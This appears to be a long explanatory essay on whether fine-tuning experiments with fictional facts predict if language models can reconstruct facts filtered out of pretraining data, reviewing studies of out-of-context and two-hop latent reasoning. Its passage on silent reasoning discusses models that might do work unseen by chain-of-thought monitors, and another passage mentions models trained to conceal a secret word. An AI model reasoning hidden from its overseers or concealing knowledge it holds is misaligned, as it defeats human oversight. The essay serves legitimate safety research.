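# Do fine-tuning experiments on fictional facts predict whether language models reconstruct missing facts from pretraining data?

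## What does it mean to reconstruct a missing fact?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training documents. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning something, such as a step in producing a pathogen, can therefore delete the text that contains it before training. This is usually called data filtering.

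Even if the developer removes every sentence that states the fact, the corpus will still contain many hints about it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, give descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as an example and ask whether a model could infer the deleted fact from such hints. If it could, the developer would also have to find the hints, which are much harder to search for than explicit statements.

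The most direct way to test whether a language model can reconstruct a missing fact is to train a large model twice, once with the fact in the corpus and once without it. Because that is expensive, much of the evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers fine-tune an existing model on invented facts and then test what else it can infer. Whether these experiments predict what happens in pretraining depends on how fine-tuning and pretraining differ.

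### How a model comes by its facts

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge mixed corpus from the tokens before it. Every error leads to a small adjustment of the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage.

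Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data and usually narrower in topic, following the definitions in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 models used 45 billion tokens in total, including reinforcement learning, which makes pretraining about 130 times as large. Experiments on invented facts use even less data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned their models on 68,580 short question-and-answer pairs.

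Continued pretraining lies between the two. The researcher takes a pretrained model and resumes next-token training on ordinary text, often with chosen documents added or removed. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a 572-million-parameter English model further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, after deleting sentences about selected facts. Although the model is tiny, this is much closer to the situation of a developer who filters pretraining data than fine-tuning on a few thousand made-up sentences is.

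Researchers use fictional facts because they cannot search a pretraining corpus well enough to tell whether a model combined facts or memorised the answer. For example, a model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have combined a fact about the song with one about John Lennon, or it may have seen the whole answer in an article. Balesni and colleagues therefore taught their models that a fictional Russ has a spouse called Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. No article about Russ existed before the experiment, so the models could not have memorised the answer or used shortcuts that pretraining may have built between real people and places. However, both the facts and the way the models learn them are artificial.

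### Three routes to Mary's native language

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives a harmless example of a missing fact. Mary is a writer whose native language is French, but no document in the corpus states this. A model might still arrive at the fact in any of three different ways.

The corpus might contain two statements that together imply the missing fact. For example, an interview mentions that Mary wrote her novel *Low Tide* in her native language, and a library catalogue lists *Low Tide* as a work in French. Neither states her native language, but if both are true, it must be French. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, or latent two-hop reasoning if the model does not write out the intermediate step. The novel is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not mentioned in the question "What is Mary's native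 language?" Mehri and Schütze class such inferences as entailment because the conclusion follows necessarily from the facts.

Or the corpus might contain no such pair of statements, only hundreds of small clues. Suppose it includes Mary's letters in English, in which she writes that she "has thirty years" and that she "assisted at" a concert. Both mistakes could come from a native speaker of French, Spanish or Italian. Another, "I live here since ten years", could also come from a German speaker. One letter isn't enough to identify her native language, but several hundred together rule out every language except French.

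Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. In their definition, the training documents *D* and the test questions *Q* come from two different processes that both depend on a hidden value *z*, in this case Mary's native language. These are written *D* ∼ φ_T(*z*) and *Q* ∼ φ_E(*z*). The questions differ in form from the documents, and the prompt contains none of the documents at test time, so a model can do well only if it has already recovered *z* in training. In one of their experiments, the hidden value was a city, and the training examples gave only its distances from other cities.

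The remaining route is statistical generalization, which Mehri and Schütze illustrate with the invented example of Mary. In their version, she grew up in France, attended French schools, writes books in French and works in French-speaking institutions. These facts make it very likely, but not certain, that French is her native language. Joseph Conrad, for example, wrote his novels in English but grew up speaking Polish. The inference relies on a general rule about people that has exceptions and seldom appears explicitly in the corpus. Mehri and Schütze regard this kind of generalization as an important part of what makes language models useful, but it also leads to errors. A model that infers Mary's native language this way is likely to infer that her classmate from a Portuguese-speaking home is a native French speaker too. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues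 (2025) argue that both correct generalization from new facts and hallucination result from the same mechanism, the association of concepts.

The inductive route, from Mary's letters, and the statistical route, from her schooling, both leave room for error, but their evidence comes from different places. Mary's native language shaped the slips in her letters, and a Spanish speaker would have made different ones. Her schooling is evidence about her language only because of what is true of other people who went to French schools. This difference matters a lot to a developer trying to block these routes. Deleting either the interview or the catalogue entry breaks the two-hop route. Blocking the inductive route means removing many documents about Mary, none of which looks like a statement of the fact. The statistical route draws partly on documents about everybody else, which no developer is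 going to delete.

### Right answers without reconstruction

A model that answers "French" may not have reconstructed anything. It may have guessed.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) illustrate the point in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* with the author Astrid Lindgren. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised the fact, or it may be relying on a heuristic that people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden. The paper examines 1,209 facts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as cases of recall. For 510 of them, the model was likely to be relying on such heuristics, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorised the fact. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) includes a case close to Mary's. Its list of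 "absent yet predictable facts" contains Hamidou Benmassoud's native language, which is French. The fact's absence from the corpus does not show how the model reached it.

Bayes' rule makes the distinction exact. Write *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ for the documents that bear on Mary. Then

P(French | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ∝ P(French) × P(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ | French).

A base-rate guess uses only the first factor on the right, which reflects how common French is among writers, or among people in general. Reconstruction also uses the second factor, though a model need not carry out the calculation explicitly. We can therefore test for reconstruction by removing the documents about Mary and checking whether the answer changes, since a base-rate guess will stay the same. A French-sounding surname is a borderline case. It is a clue about Mary, but it appears in the question, so a model can use it even if the corpus never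 mentions her.

A model can still guess when the entities are invented. Saynova and colleagues filled their templates with generated names and still collected 8,352 confident completions from GPT-2 XL that fitted a known bias. Experimenters therefore need a baseline to account for guessing. Treutlein and colleagues mostly use a shuffled baseline, which measures how much probability the model gives one invented item's correct answer when asked about a different item. In Mary's case, that means asking for the native language of other invented writers and counting only the extra probability the model gives "French" for Mary.

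Scores also depend on how the wrong answers are chosen. Oji and colleagues gave their models five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%. Before it had seen any Persian, the English model scored 31.4% on Persian questions when the wrong options were drawn at random from the same category, and 26.0% when they were close neighbours of the right one. Choosing French over Korean and Swahili is easier than choosing it over Spanish and Catalan, so it is weaker evidence that the model has reconstructed the fact.

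A model can also appear to reconstruct a fact when a statement of it was left in the training data. For example, a filter that deletes every sentence containing both "Mary" and "French" would keep the passage "Mary published her first novel at thirty. She wrote it in French, her native language," because neither sentence contains both words. A model trained on this passage that later gives Mary's native language as French has recalled a fact stated in its training data.

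Oji and colleagues found something that looks like this. Their model scored 46.6% on the harder questions when trained on the full Persian corpus. The score fell to 40.0% when they deleted the sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact, and to 32.4% when they deleted every sentence that names the subject. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence with a relevant name in it. The model then scored 47.2%, so losing text does not by itself explain the drop. They hypothesize that after the lighter deletion the model still picked up facts from the wider document, across sentence boundaries.

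That is plausible, but the gap between 40.0% and 32.4% does not show how much of the surviving signal came from leftover statements and how much from clues, because the lighter deletion leaves both in place and the heavier one removes both. The same ambiguity applies to the finding in *Rewriting History* (2025) that removing the documents relevant to a fact does not always prevent a model from learning it. Observing reconstruction in a real corpus requires deleting the statements while keeping the clues, which is hard to do in practice.

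### Silent inference and written reasoning

A model produces each token in a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the network's layers once. If it answers a question immediately, any reasoning has to happen inside the network. It can also write out a chain of thought first, building each step on what it has already written.

Evans (2026), a co-author of both *Connecting the Dots* and the two-hop paper, illustrates the difference in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts silently, whereas one that first writes down the year 1989 has split a hard question into two easy ones. Likewise, once a model has written that Mary used her native language for *Low Tide*, it has the title in its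 text and only needs to recall the book's language. Evans adds that some inductive inference may happen during training itself, as the network finds a compact way to fit many scattered examples. He also acknowledges that researchers often do not know whether a model has reasoned or memorised.

Both research papers focus on silent inference, in which the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues wanted to know whether people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, which would be a weak safeguard if the model could do the same work without writing anything. For a developer who filters hazardous facts out of the training data, a model's failure to infer them silently is little reassurance, because someone seeking such a fact will let the model reason in writing at length. A reader made a similar point under the authors' post about *Connecting the Dots* on the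 Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The reader argued that the ability to rebuild a dangerous capability through written reasoning would be even harder to remove, especially in more capable models.

### From invented facts to real ones

The inference from small experiments to real corpora has a simple form.

1. A model fine-tuned on fictional facts does X.
2. Models learn and store pretrained facts in relevantly the same way as fine-tuned ones.
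3. So a pretrained model does X with real facts.

A fine-tuning experiment may show a success, such as a model naming the hidden city, or a failure, such as a model being unable to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Successes suggest the alarming conclusion that models can reconstruct facts filtered from their pretraining data, while failures suggest the reassuring conclusion that they can't. Both conclusions assume that fine-tuning is similar to pretraining. A critic who dismisses the successes as artefacts of fine-tuning therefore can't take the failures at face value, unless there is reason to think that fine-tuning misleads in only one direction.

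The experimenters do not claim to have such a reason. Balesni and colleagues warn that memorised answers and shortcuts can produce "spurious successes", and that artificial set-ups can produce "spurious failures". Treutlein and colleagues think that inference could be harder in pretraining, where the data is heterogeneous and mostly irrelevant to any given fact, but that the greater diversity of the data could also help. Writing in 2024 about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they judged that models of that time were unlikely to be able to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety.

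The similarity premise could fail in several ways. Evidence is far denser in a fine-tuning set. The hidden-city models were fine-tuned on 5,045 examples for each city and no other text, whereas the clues to a real fact may be scattered among trillions of pretraining tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, may differ between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model in fine-tuning can also connect a new fact to many it already knows, while a model early in pretraining knows little. Even a fact that a model recalls may be what Mehri and Schütze call inert, meaning that it does not support further learning in a given task. Facts learned in fine-tuning may also be stored in another form or in other layers, where the result of one lookup cannot be used in the next. Finally, the open models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned have 7 and 8 billion weights, while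 a frontier developer who filters a corpus is training a much larger model.

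## Can fine-tuning teach a model a fact that its examples only imply?

Fine-tuning can teach a model an implied fact in simple cases, a claim that goes back to *Connecting the Dots*. In that paper, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on evidence for a fact without stating the fact itself. Berglund and colleagues had shown something weaker in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, and a model prompted as Pangolin then answered in German. This result was weaker because the training data stated outright that Pangolin answers in German.

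Following their definition, they generated both the training documents and the test questions from a hidden value *z*. They tested GPT-3.5 on five such tasks and GPT-4 on four of them.

### Finding a city from its distances

In the Locations task, *z* consists of the positions of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which appear only under code names such as "City 50337". Each training example gives the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place. In one example, City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and in another it is north of Kinshasa.

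The researchers compared each coded city with 500 named cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer. They covered both distance and direction, with five phrasings of each, which made 5,000 examples per coded city. Comparisons among the coded cities added 45, bringing the total to 5,045 examples per city and 25,225 in all. The researchers also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres, in case the model had memorised the exact figure in pretraining.

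They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such a dataset ten times, each time for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and with new code names and wording. The models learned the training task fairly well. For distant cities that were not in the training data, their estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. When asked which city a code name stood for, they answered correctly 56% of the time. They also put 57% probability on the right local dish when the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, although this question requires the further step of connecting the place to its food.

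For the open question about the city's name, the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the shuffled baseline. With five cities, this baseline cannot average more than 20%, because a model's probabilities for the five names add up to at most 1. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning. When the options were a country and its neighbours, this model tended to pick the country in the middle of the map, so it would have guessed France correctly without any evidence. The researchers therefore listed France among the neighbours of Belgium. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on country, city and food.

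The design made the task easier. Every prompt, in training and testing, began by explaining that a GPS company encodes cities around the world with unique IDs and that the assistant can look up their real names. With that hint, the model only had to choose among cities it already knew.

The cities are also famous. When the researchers tried Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after they added distances to nearby places in Turkey. Yet the models could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Istanbul and Ankara, roughly 350 kilometres. So the problem was probably not the precision of the distances but Ankara's obscurity, which gave it too low a prior for the evidence to overcome. The researchers therefore chose five famous cities, so the 56% comes from favourable cases. A fact that a developer has deleted throughout a corpus would be obscure to the model,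 as Ankara was.

### Coins, functions and parities

Locations gives the model far more evidence than it needs, since three exact distances are generally enough to fix a point on the globe. In the Coins task, each document reports a single flip of a named coin. Some coins land on one side 70% of the time and others 80%. Suppose the two biases are equally likely and someone sees *H* heads in *n* flips. The best strategy is to answer 0.8 if *H* reaches some threshold τ, and its chance of error is

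½ P(*H* ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ P(*H* < τ | 0.8).

It takes at least 122 flips to bring this below 10%, so a model that can tell the coins apart must have combined many documents.

When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, models trained on either coin preferred 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. From the probabilities the models gave each answer, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The weights clearly contained information about the coin's bias, but a user who simply asked would get the wrong answer from every model trained on a 0.7 coin. GPT-3.5 also failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did this well.

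In Functions, the training data consists of 96,000 short Python programs that use 19 functions with random names, each of which turns one number into another. After training, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of most of the simple ones. In a separate run with larger constants, it also defined *x* + 883, which is unlikely to appear often in pretraining data. The failures are hard to explain. The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. They were also weak at combining functions. Their scores exceeded the baseline by 20% for adding or subtracting two functions and by 6% for applying one after another, even though they had been trained on both operations with other functions.

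Models that could compute a function could not always state it. In the forum discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one author compared how well each model predicted a function outside the range of its training inputs with how well it defined the function, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model predicted 1.75*x* with 82% accuracy on such inputs but gave definitions like 2*x* and 3.5*x*. If the model used a single stored rule both to compute and to describe the function, the two scores would probably be much closer.

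Parity Learning uses eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training example shows only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers repeated the task with Llama 3, an open model, using twelve times as many examples. Both the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions beat the baseline, and the smaller one was better at stating a variable's value directly.

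In all of these tasks the hidden value has a name, such as "City 50337", and the network could store the value by changing what it associates with that name. The Mixture of Functions task has no such names. Each document applies one of two functions to three numbers, with no indication of which function it is or that there are two. GPT-3.5 learned to continue these documents almost perfectly. It was poor at picking the two functions from a list of five, though better than the baseline. This task is the most like a real corpus, where the clues to a missing fact may have no label in common, and it produced some of the weakest results.

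GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave both models. On Coins, Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, GPT-4 fitted the training data no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage was in answering the new questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the ability may grow with scale, but they warn that OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently. The Llama 3 result shows no clear trend.

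The researchers also put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model then essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, and did worse than the fine-tuned models on the other tasks. They infer that a fine-tuned model more likely learns the hidden value during fine-tuning than recalls its training examples at test time and works out the answer from them. That seems right for immediate answers, but they did not let the model reason in writing about the examples. With a chain of thought, a capable model could probably locate City 50337 from a few distances.

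The choice of tasks also matters. The authors acknowledge that they chose tasks they expected to work and adjusted the difficulty until the tasks worked, although they had to discard few.

### A new name for a known place

GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris before it was fine-tuned. One reader of the forum post argued that fine-tuning therefore only had to connect the code name to a concept the model already had. The reader argued similarly that GPT-4 must have some way to represent the function *x* − 176, because it can discuss that expression whether or not it ever appeared in the training data. An author replied that this was a reasonable explanation, but that the models were much more reliable on the training task, such as predicting distances, than on questions about the hidden value, such as which city the code name stood for.

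How much this objection matters for data filtering depends on the missing fact. A model trained on Mary's letters has data about both Mary and the French language, and lacks only the link between them. Locations is a reasonable analogue of that case, because it also requires the model to link a name to something familiar. It is a poor analogue of a fact whose content is missing, such as a quantity that somebody had to measure. A *Connecting the Dots* author argued in the forum discussion that people learned some facts only after extensive experiments, so removing a whole subject area from the corpus would probably make those facts extremely hard to infer. The function *x* + 883 comes closer to new content, since the model had to construct it, but it is only one addition, and the model was trained on thousands of examples of it.

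Another reader was more alarmed, worrying that once training has created one implicit concept, further training could use it to build another, and so on, until the model had knowledge very different from anything in its data. This is possible in principle, but the 6% gain for applying one function after another suggests that GPT-3.5, at least, did little of this.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the network

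In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the Locations and Functions tasks on an open model, Gemma 3 12B, and examined what had changed inside it. They also used a task in which a model learns to make risky choices that are never labelled as risky, and afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker.

They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where part of a layer used to compute *Wx* from its input *x*, it now computes *Wx* + *BAx*, and training adjusts only the small matrices *A* and *B*. The extra term could in principle point in a different direction for every input. Wang and colleagues measured it on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For Locations, Functions and the risk task, it nearly always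 lay along the same line. To a good approximation,

*BAx* ≈ *c*(*x*) *v*,

where *v* is a fixed vector and only the number *c*(*x*) depends on the input.

A vector like *v* is called a steering vector, because adding it to a network's internal activity steers the output towards some topic or manner. Wang and colleagues next trained such a vector directly, without LoRA. In Locations and Functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name. It worked at least as well as LoRA. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant concept, that other parts of the network use this representation to answer many kinds of question, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it. The forum reader had proposed a similar explanation.

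The evidence for the hypothesis is better for risk than for cities. In the model that learned to make safe choices, the words most closely aligned with the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. For Tokyo, the closest words were fragments with no visible connection to the city. The learned vectors in Locations and Functions were also usually very different from the obvious candidate, which for London is the difference between the network's activity on "London" and on "City 12345". Retraining from another random start produced a different vector. Many vectors seem able to produce the right answers, and it is unclear what they have in common.

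The replication was fragile too. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, the more common practice, the model showed negligible out-of-context reasoning on Locations and Functions. Training a single well-chosen layer gave high accuracy on the function 3*x* + 2 and some success with Tokyo. They suspect that the all-layer version overfits its training data. Whether Gemma infers the hidden city therefore depends on which layers are trained, a choice unrelated to the evidence about the city.

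### Clues in a mixed corpus

Wang and colleagues did not mix their training examples with other text, so we can only infer whether steering vectors also form in pretraining. The mechanism doesn't require the clues to be next to each other. Each of Mary's mistakes is slightly easier to predict if her name activates the network's representation of French speakers. Training on each of her letters would then push the weights a little in the same direction, even with millions of unrelated documents in between.

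But the pushes will add up only if the network already represents French speakers when it reads the letters. That is a safe assumption in fine-tuning but not early in pretraining. The network might also learn Mary's habits one by one, such as writing that she "has thirty years", without connecting them to French. The change also has to be confined to Mary. A vector that affected every document would make the rest of the corpus harder to predict, so training on that corpus should remove it. A narrow fine-tuning set lacks this unrelated text, which may be why the same direction appeared in the passage about Trafalgar.

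The model can attach the change to Mary's name. The laboratory protocols that bear on a deleted step may share no name or label like "City 50337" that marks them as evidence about one thing, since their titles and subjects differ. The poor results on Mixture of Functions suggest that inference is much harder without such a label. If Wang and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the success on Locations is more reason to worry that models will reconstruct facts about a named person or substance than that they will piece together a procedure from unrelated documents.

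### Experiments with words instead of numbers

Later studies have used clues in ordinary language, with mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can use facts from its training data to find the best explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed the models sample conversations and asked for the chatbot's name.

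GPT-4o could identify Pangolin. Neither model did well with the others, and GPT-4o was less likely to name Axolotl after reading its vowel-heavy answers than before. The observations were also in the prompt, so the models had to recall only the descriptions from training.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues put the observations into the training data as well. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. Models that had previously learned the chatbot descriptions picked up this habit more strongly than models that had not. They may have inferred that they were supposed to be Axolotl, or the descriptions may have just made the habit easier to learn. In the discussion of *Cross-context abduction*, an earlier forum version of the study, the author reported mixed results on this point and was not sure that the models were making this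 inference.

The word-guessing game in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) is closer to Mary's letters. It uses 20 models, each fine-tuned on conversations full of hints about one common English noun. The noun never appears in the data, and the hints draw on things like its etymology and connotations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model has learned its word by having it produce 1,000 new hints, which GPT-4 rates for how well they fit. But the model practised giving hints in training. Treutlein and colleagues found that a model can do very well on its training task and still be unable to state the hidden value, so good hints would be weaker evidence than the name of a city. The models were also trained to conceal the word, so asking them directly is a poor test.

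In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples of support for teams from the American South and another on 98 examples for teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, both drifted from the original model in similar ways, with no clear political direction, and became less coherent. If generalization comes from associating concepts, as Huang and colleagues propose, one might have expected the models to pick up the regional politics. But about 100 examples is very few, and a person's favourite team is weak evidence of their politics. The models may also have inferred the region but not its politics, which Terry's test would have missed because all nine questions were political.

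All of these experiments start from a pretrained model, as do the four studies that Evans lists under inductive reasoning in his 2026 primer, including *Connecting the Dots* and the paper by Wang and colleagues. There appears to be no published test of inductive out-of-context reasoning at pretraining scale. In such a test, researchers could scatter the distances to a coded city through an ordinary corpus, train a model on it from scratch and then ask the model for the city's name.

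## Can a model combine two facts it learned separately?

The two-hop route to Mary's native language needs only the interview and the catalogue entry, which is much less evidence than the inductive route needs. But when models learn two such facts in fine-tuning, they often fail to combine them without writing out the intermediate steps.

### Two fictional facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. For every triplet, the training data presented the two facts as separate questions and answers, with 30 phrasings of each. For 450 of the triplets, it also included the two-hop question, which asks where the first person's spouse was born, both with a chain of thought and with only the answer. These examples gave the models a chance to learn how to combine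 facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance, even with some help. The prompts included 20 examples from the training data, and the two open models could choose only among the possible answers.

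A model can learn something without ever giving it as its answer, as the models trained on coin flips did. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on an answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen had nearly the same loss on the correct cities as on cities shuffled among the questions, so the two models showed no sign of having connected Russ with Showing.

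### Attempts to repair the failure

The order in which the network stores the facts may be part of the explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind all of these models, runs through its layers in a fixed order. Suppose it stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time it has retrieved "Hay", it has already passed the layer where it could have looked up the birthplace. Storage order can't be the whole explanation, though, because if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models would get about half of the questions right.

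Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by controlling which layers of Llama stored each fact. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on the two-hop examples, and ran this sequence twice. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made Llama worse at recalling single facts and at written reasoning, which may have contributed to the poor two-hop results.

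They also tried to teach the first hop directly. Ordinary training looks only at the final answer, so a network can do well by memorising that the question about Russ's spouse goes with "Showing". The researchers added a second term to the loss:

L = L_LM + *c* L_aux.

Here L_LM is the ordinary loss on the text, *c* is a small constant, and L_aux is low when the network's internal activity points to Hay just after the words "Russ's spouse". L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on new ones, as did the answers. The network had apparently memorised which name to retrieve for each training question. Another limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that L_aux rewards retrieving Hay but not using Hay to look anything up.

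When both facts were in the same fine-tuning document, Llama did answer some of the new two-hop questions immediately. It could also do this without fine-tuning if the facts were in its prompt, even when mixed with facts about ten other triplets. In the fine-tuning documents, putting a few sentences about Russ's height and his love of bouldering between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

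When the two facts share a training document, the model may succeed without combining them. If "Russ" comes before "Showing" in the same document, training can build a direct link between the two names, and the model doesn't need Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. For a developer filtering data, documents that mention both of the things a deleted fact connects are therefore a separate danger. A review of *Low Tide* might quote Mary's interview in one paragraph and discuss the French prose in another. Without ever stating her native language, the review could teach a model to associate her with French.

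### One fictional fact and one natural fact

Llama did better when only one of the two facts was fictional. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that link invented people to real things. In one dataset, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama on these facts alone and then asked, for example, who created Nadia's favourite programming language. Llama had to supply the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its pretraining.

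Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing anything out. That sounds low, but a model can't combine a fact it doesn't know. If a correct answer requires both facts, and knowing one is independent of knowing the other, the ceiling is about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64,

and 0.20 / 0.64 ≈ 0.31. So Llama succeeded in roughly three out of ten cases where it had both facts.

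This is only an estimate. The averages cover 63 types of question with very different scores, and the true rate would be lower because some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. The names may also contain clues. In another example from the paper, Nadia's country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Comparing the loss with that of shuffled answers doesn't remove such a clue. But her surname has no connection to Scala, so it can't explain success on questions about programming languages. Balesni and colleagues regard the experiment as definitive evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, and scores of this kind are hard to explain otherwise.

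Besides the origin of the second fact, the mixed experiment differed in using a much lower learning rate, 20 epochs instead of one, and no paraphrases. In preliminary experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that none of these differences explains the gap. The names also differed. Those in the fully fictional experiment are ordinary English words, such as Hay, Showing and Walking, which the researchers chose because each is a single token. In pretraining data, "hay" usually means animal feed and is rarely a person's name, so such names may be unusually bad bridge entities.

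The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), claimed in its subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The mixed result shows that this claim is too general, and the researchers later dropped the title.

### How a pretrained fact becomes usable

The mixed experiment builds on a design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They also propose an explanation for why a pretrained fact can serve as the second hop.

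Suppose a model learns in fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and is then asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. Feng and colleagues explain how the model answers in terms of three groups of network components. Upstream components process the question and produce a representation of John Doe. Informative components, whose weights changed in fine-tuning, map this representation to Tokyo, and downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese. The upstream and downstream components existed before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning only has to add the link from John Doe to Tokyo.

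The researchers tested this on OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, using the new fact as either the first or the second hop. In the second-hop version, the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the question asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave each one. A mean rank of 0 means the correct answer always came first, and an untrained model scores a little over 9. They then froze some layers during fine-tuning to see which ones mattered.

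| Layers frozen | Mean rank, new fact as first hop | Mean rank, new fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly whichever group of layers was trainable. But it could use a new fact as a first hop only if the earlier layers were trainable, and as a second hop only if the last eight layers were.

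This makes the failed layer-order experiment less informative. Balesni and colleagues put the birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 of Llama, which has 32 layers, like OLMo. If Llama resembles OLMo, those layers are too early for a second hop. But storage in the wrong layers can't fully explain the failure, because Llama also failed when all of its layers were trainable.

Feng and colleagues propose that downstream components form when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. For example, a model that has learned where a person lives may then be trained on a sentence about the language spoken in that person's city. It can memorise the sentence, or it can learn to retrieve the person's city and map it to a language. The second solution also works for people the model learns about later.

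If so, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, the researchers invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and secretly assigned an animal to each city. If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained models on both kinds of sentence and then fine-tuned them on "dax" facts about new people. Models that had seen the "dax" sentences before the "wug" sentences, or mixed with them, could infer the new people's animals. Models that had seen all the "wug" sentences first did much worse, although they had learned the same sentences.

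The researchers also tried to transplant the skill. They took the change in weights from training on the implications and added it to a model that had learned different "dax" facts:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F).

Here W_F and W_F′ are the weights after training on the original and the altered facts, and W_F,Impl are the weights after further training on the original implications. The graft improved the mean rank of the correct animals under the altered facts from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that grafted the change from training on the implications alone, the rank only reached 8.38. The graft also carried over some of the original answers, so the model had partly memorised them.

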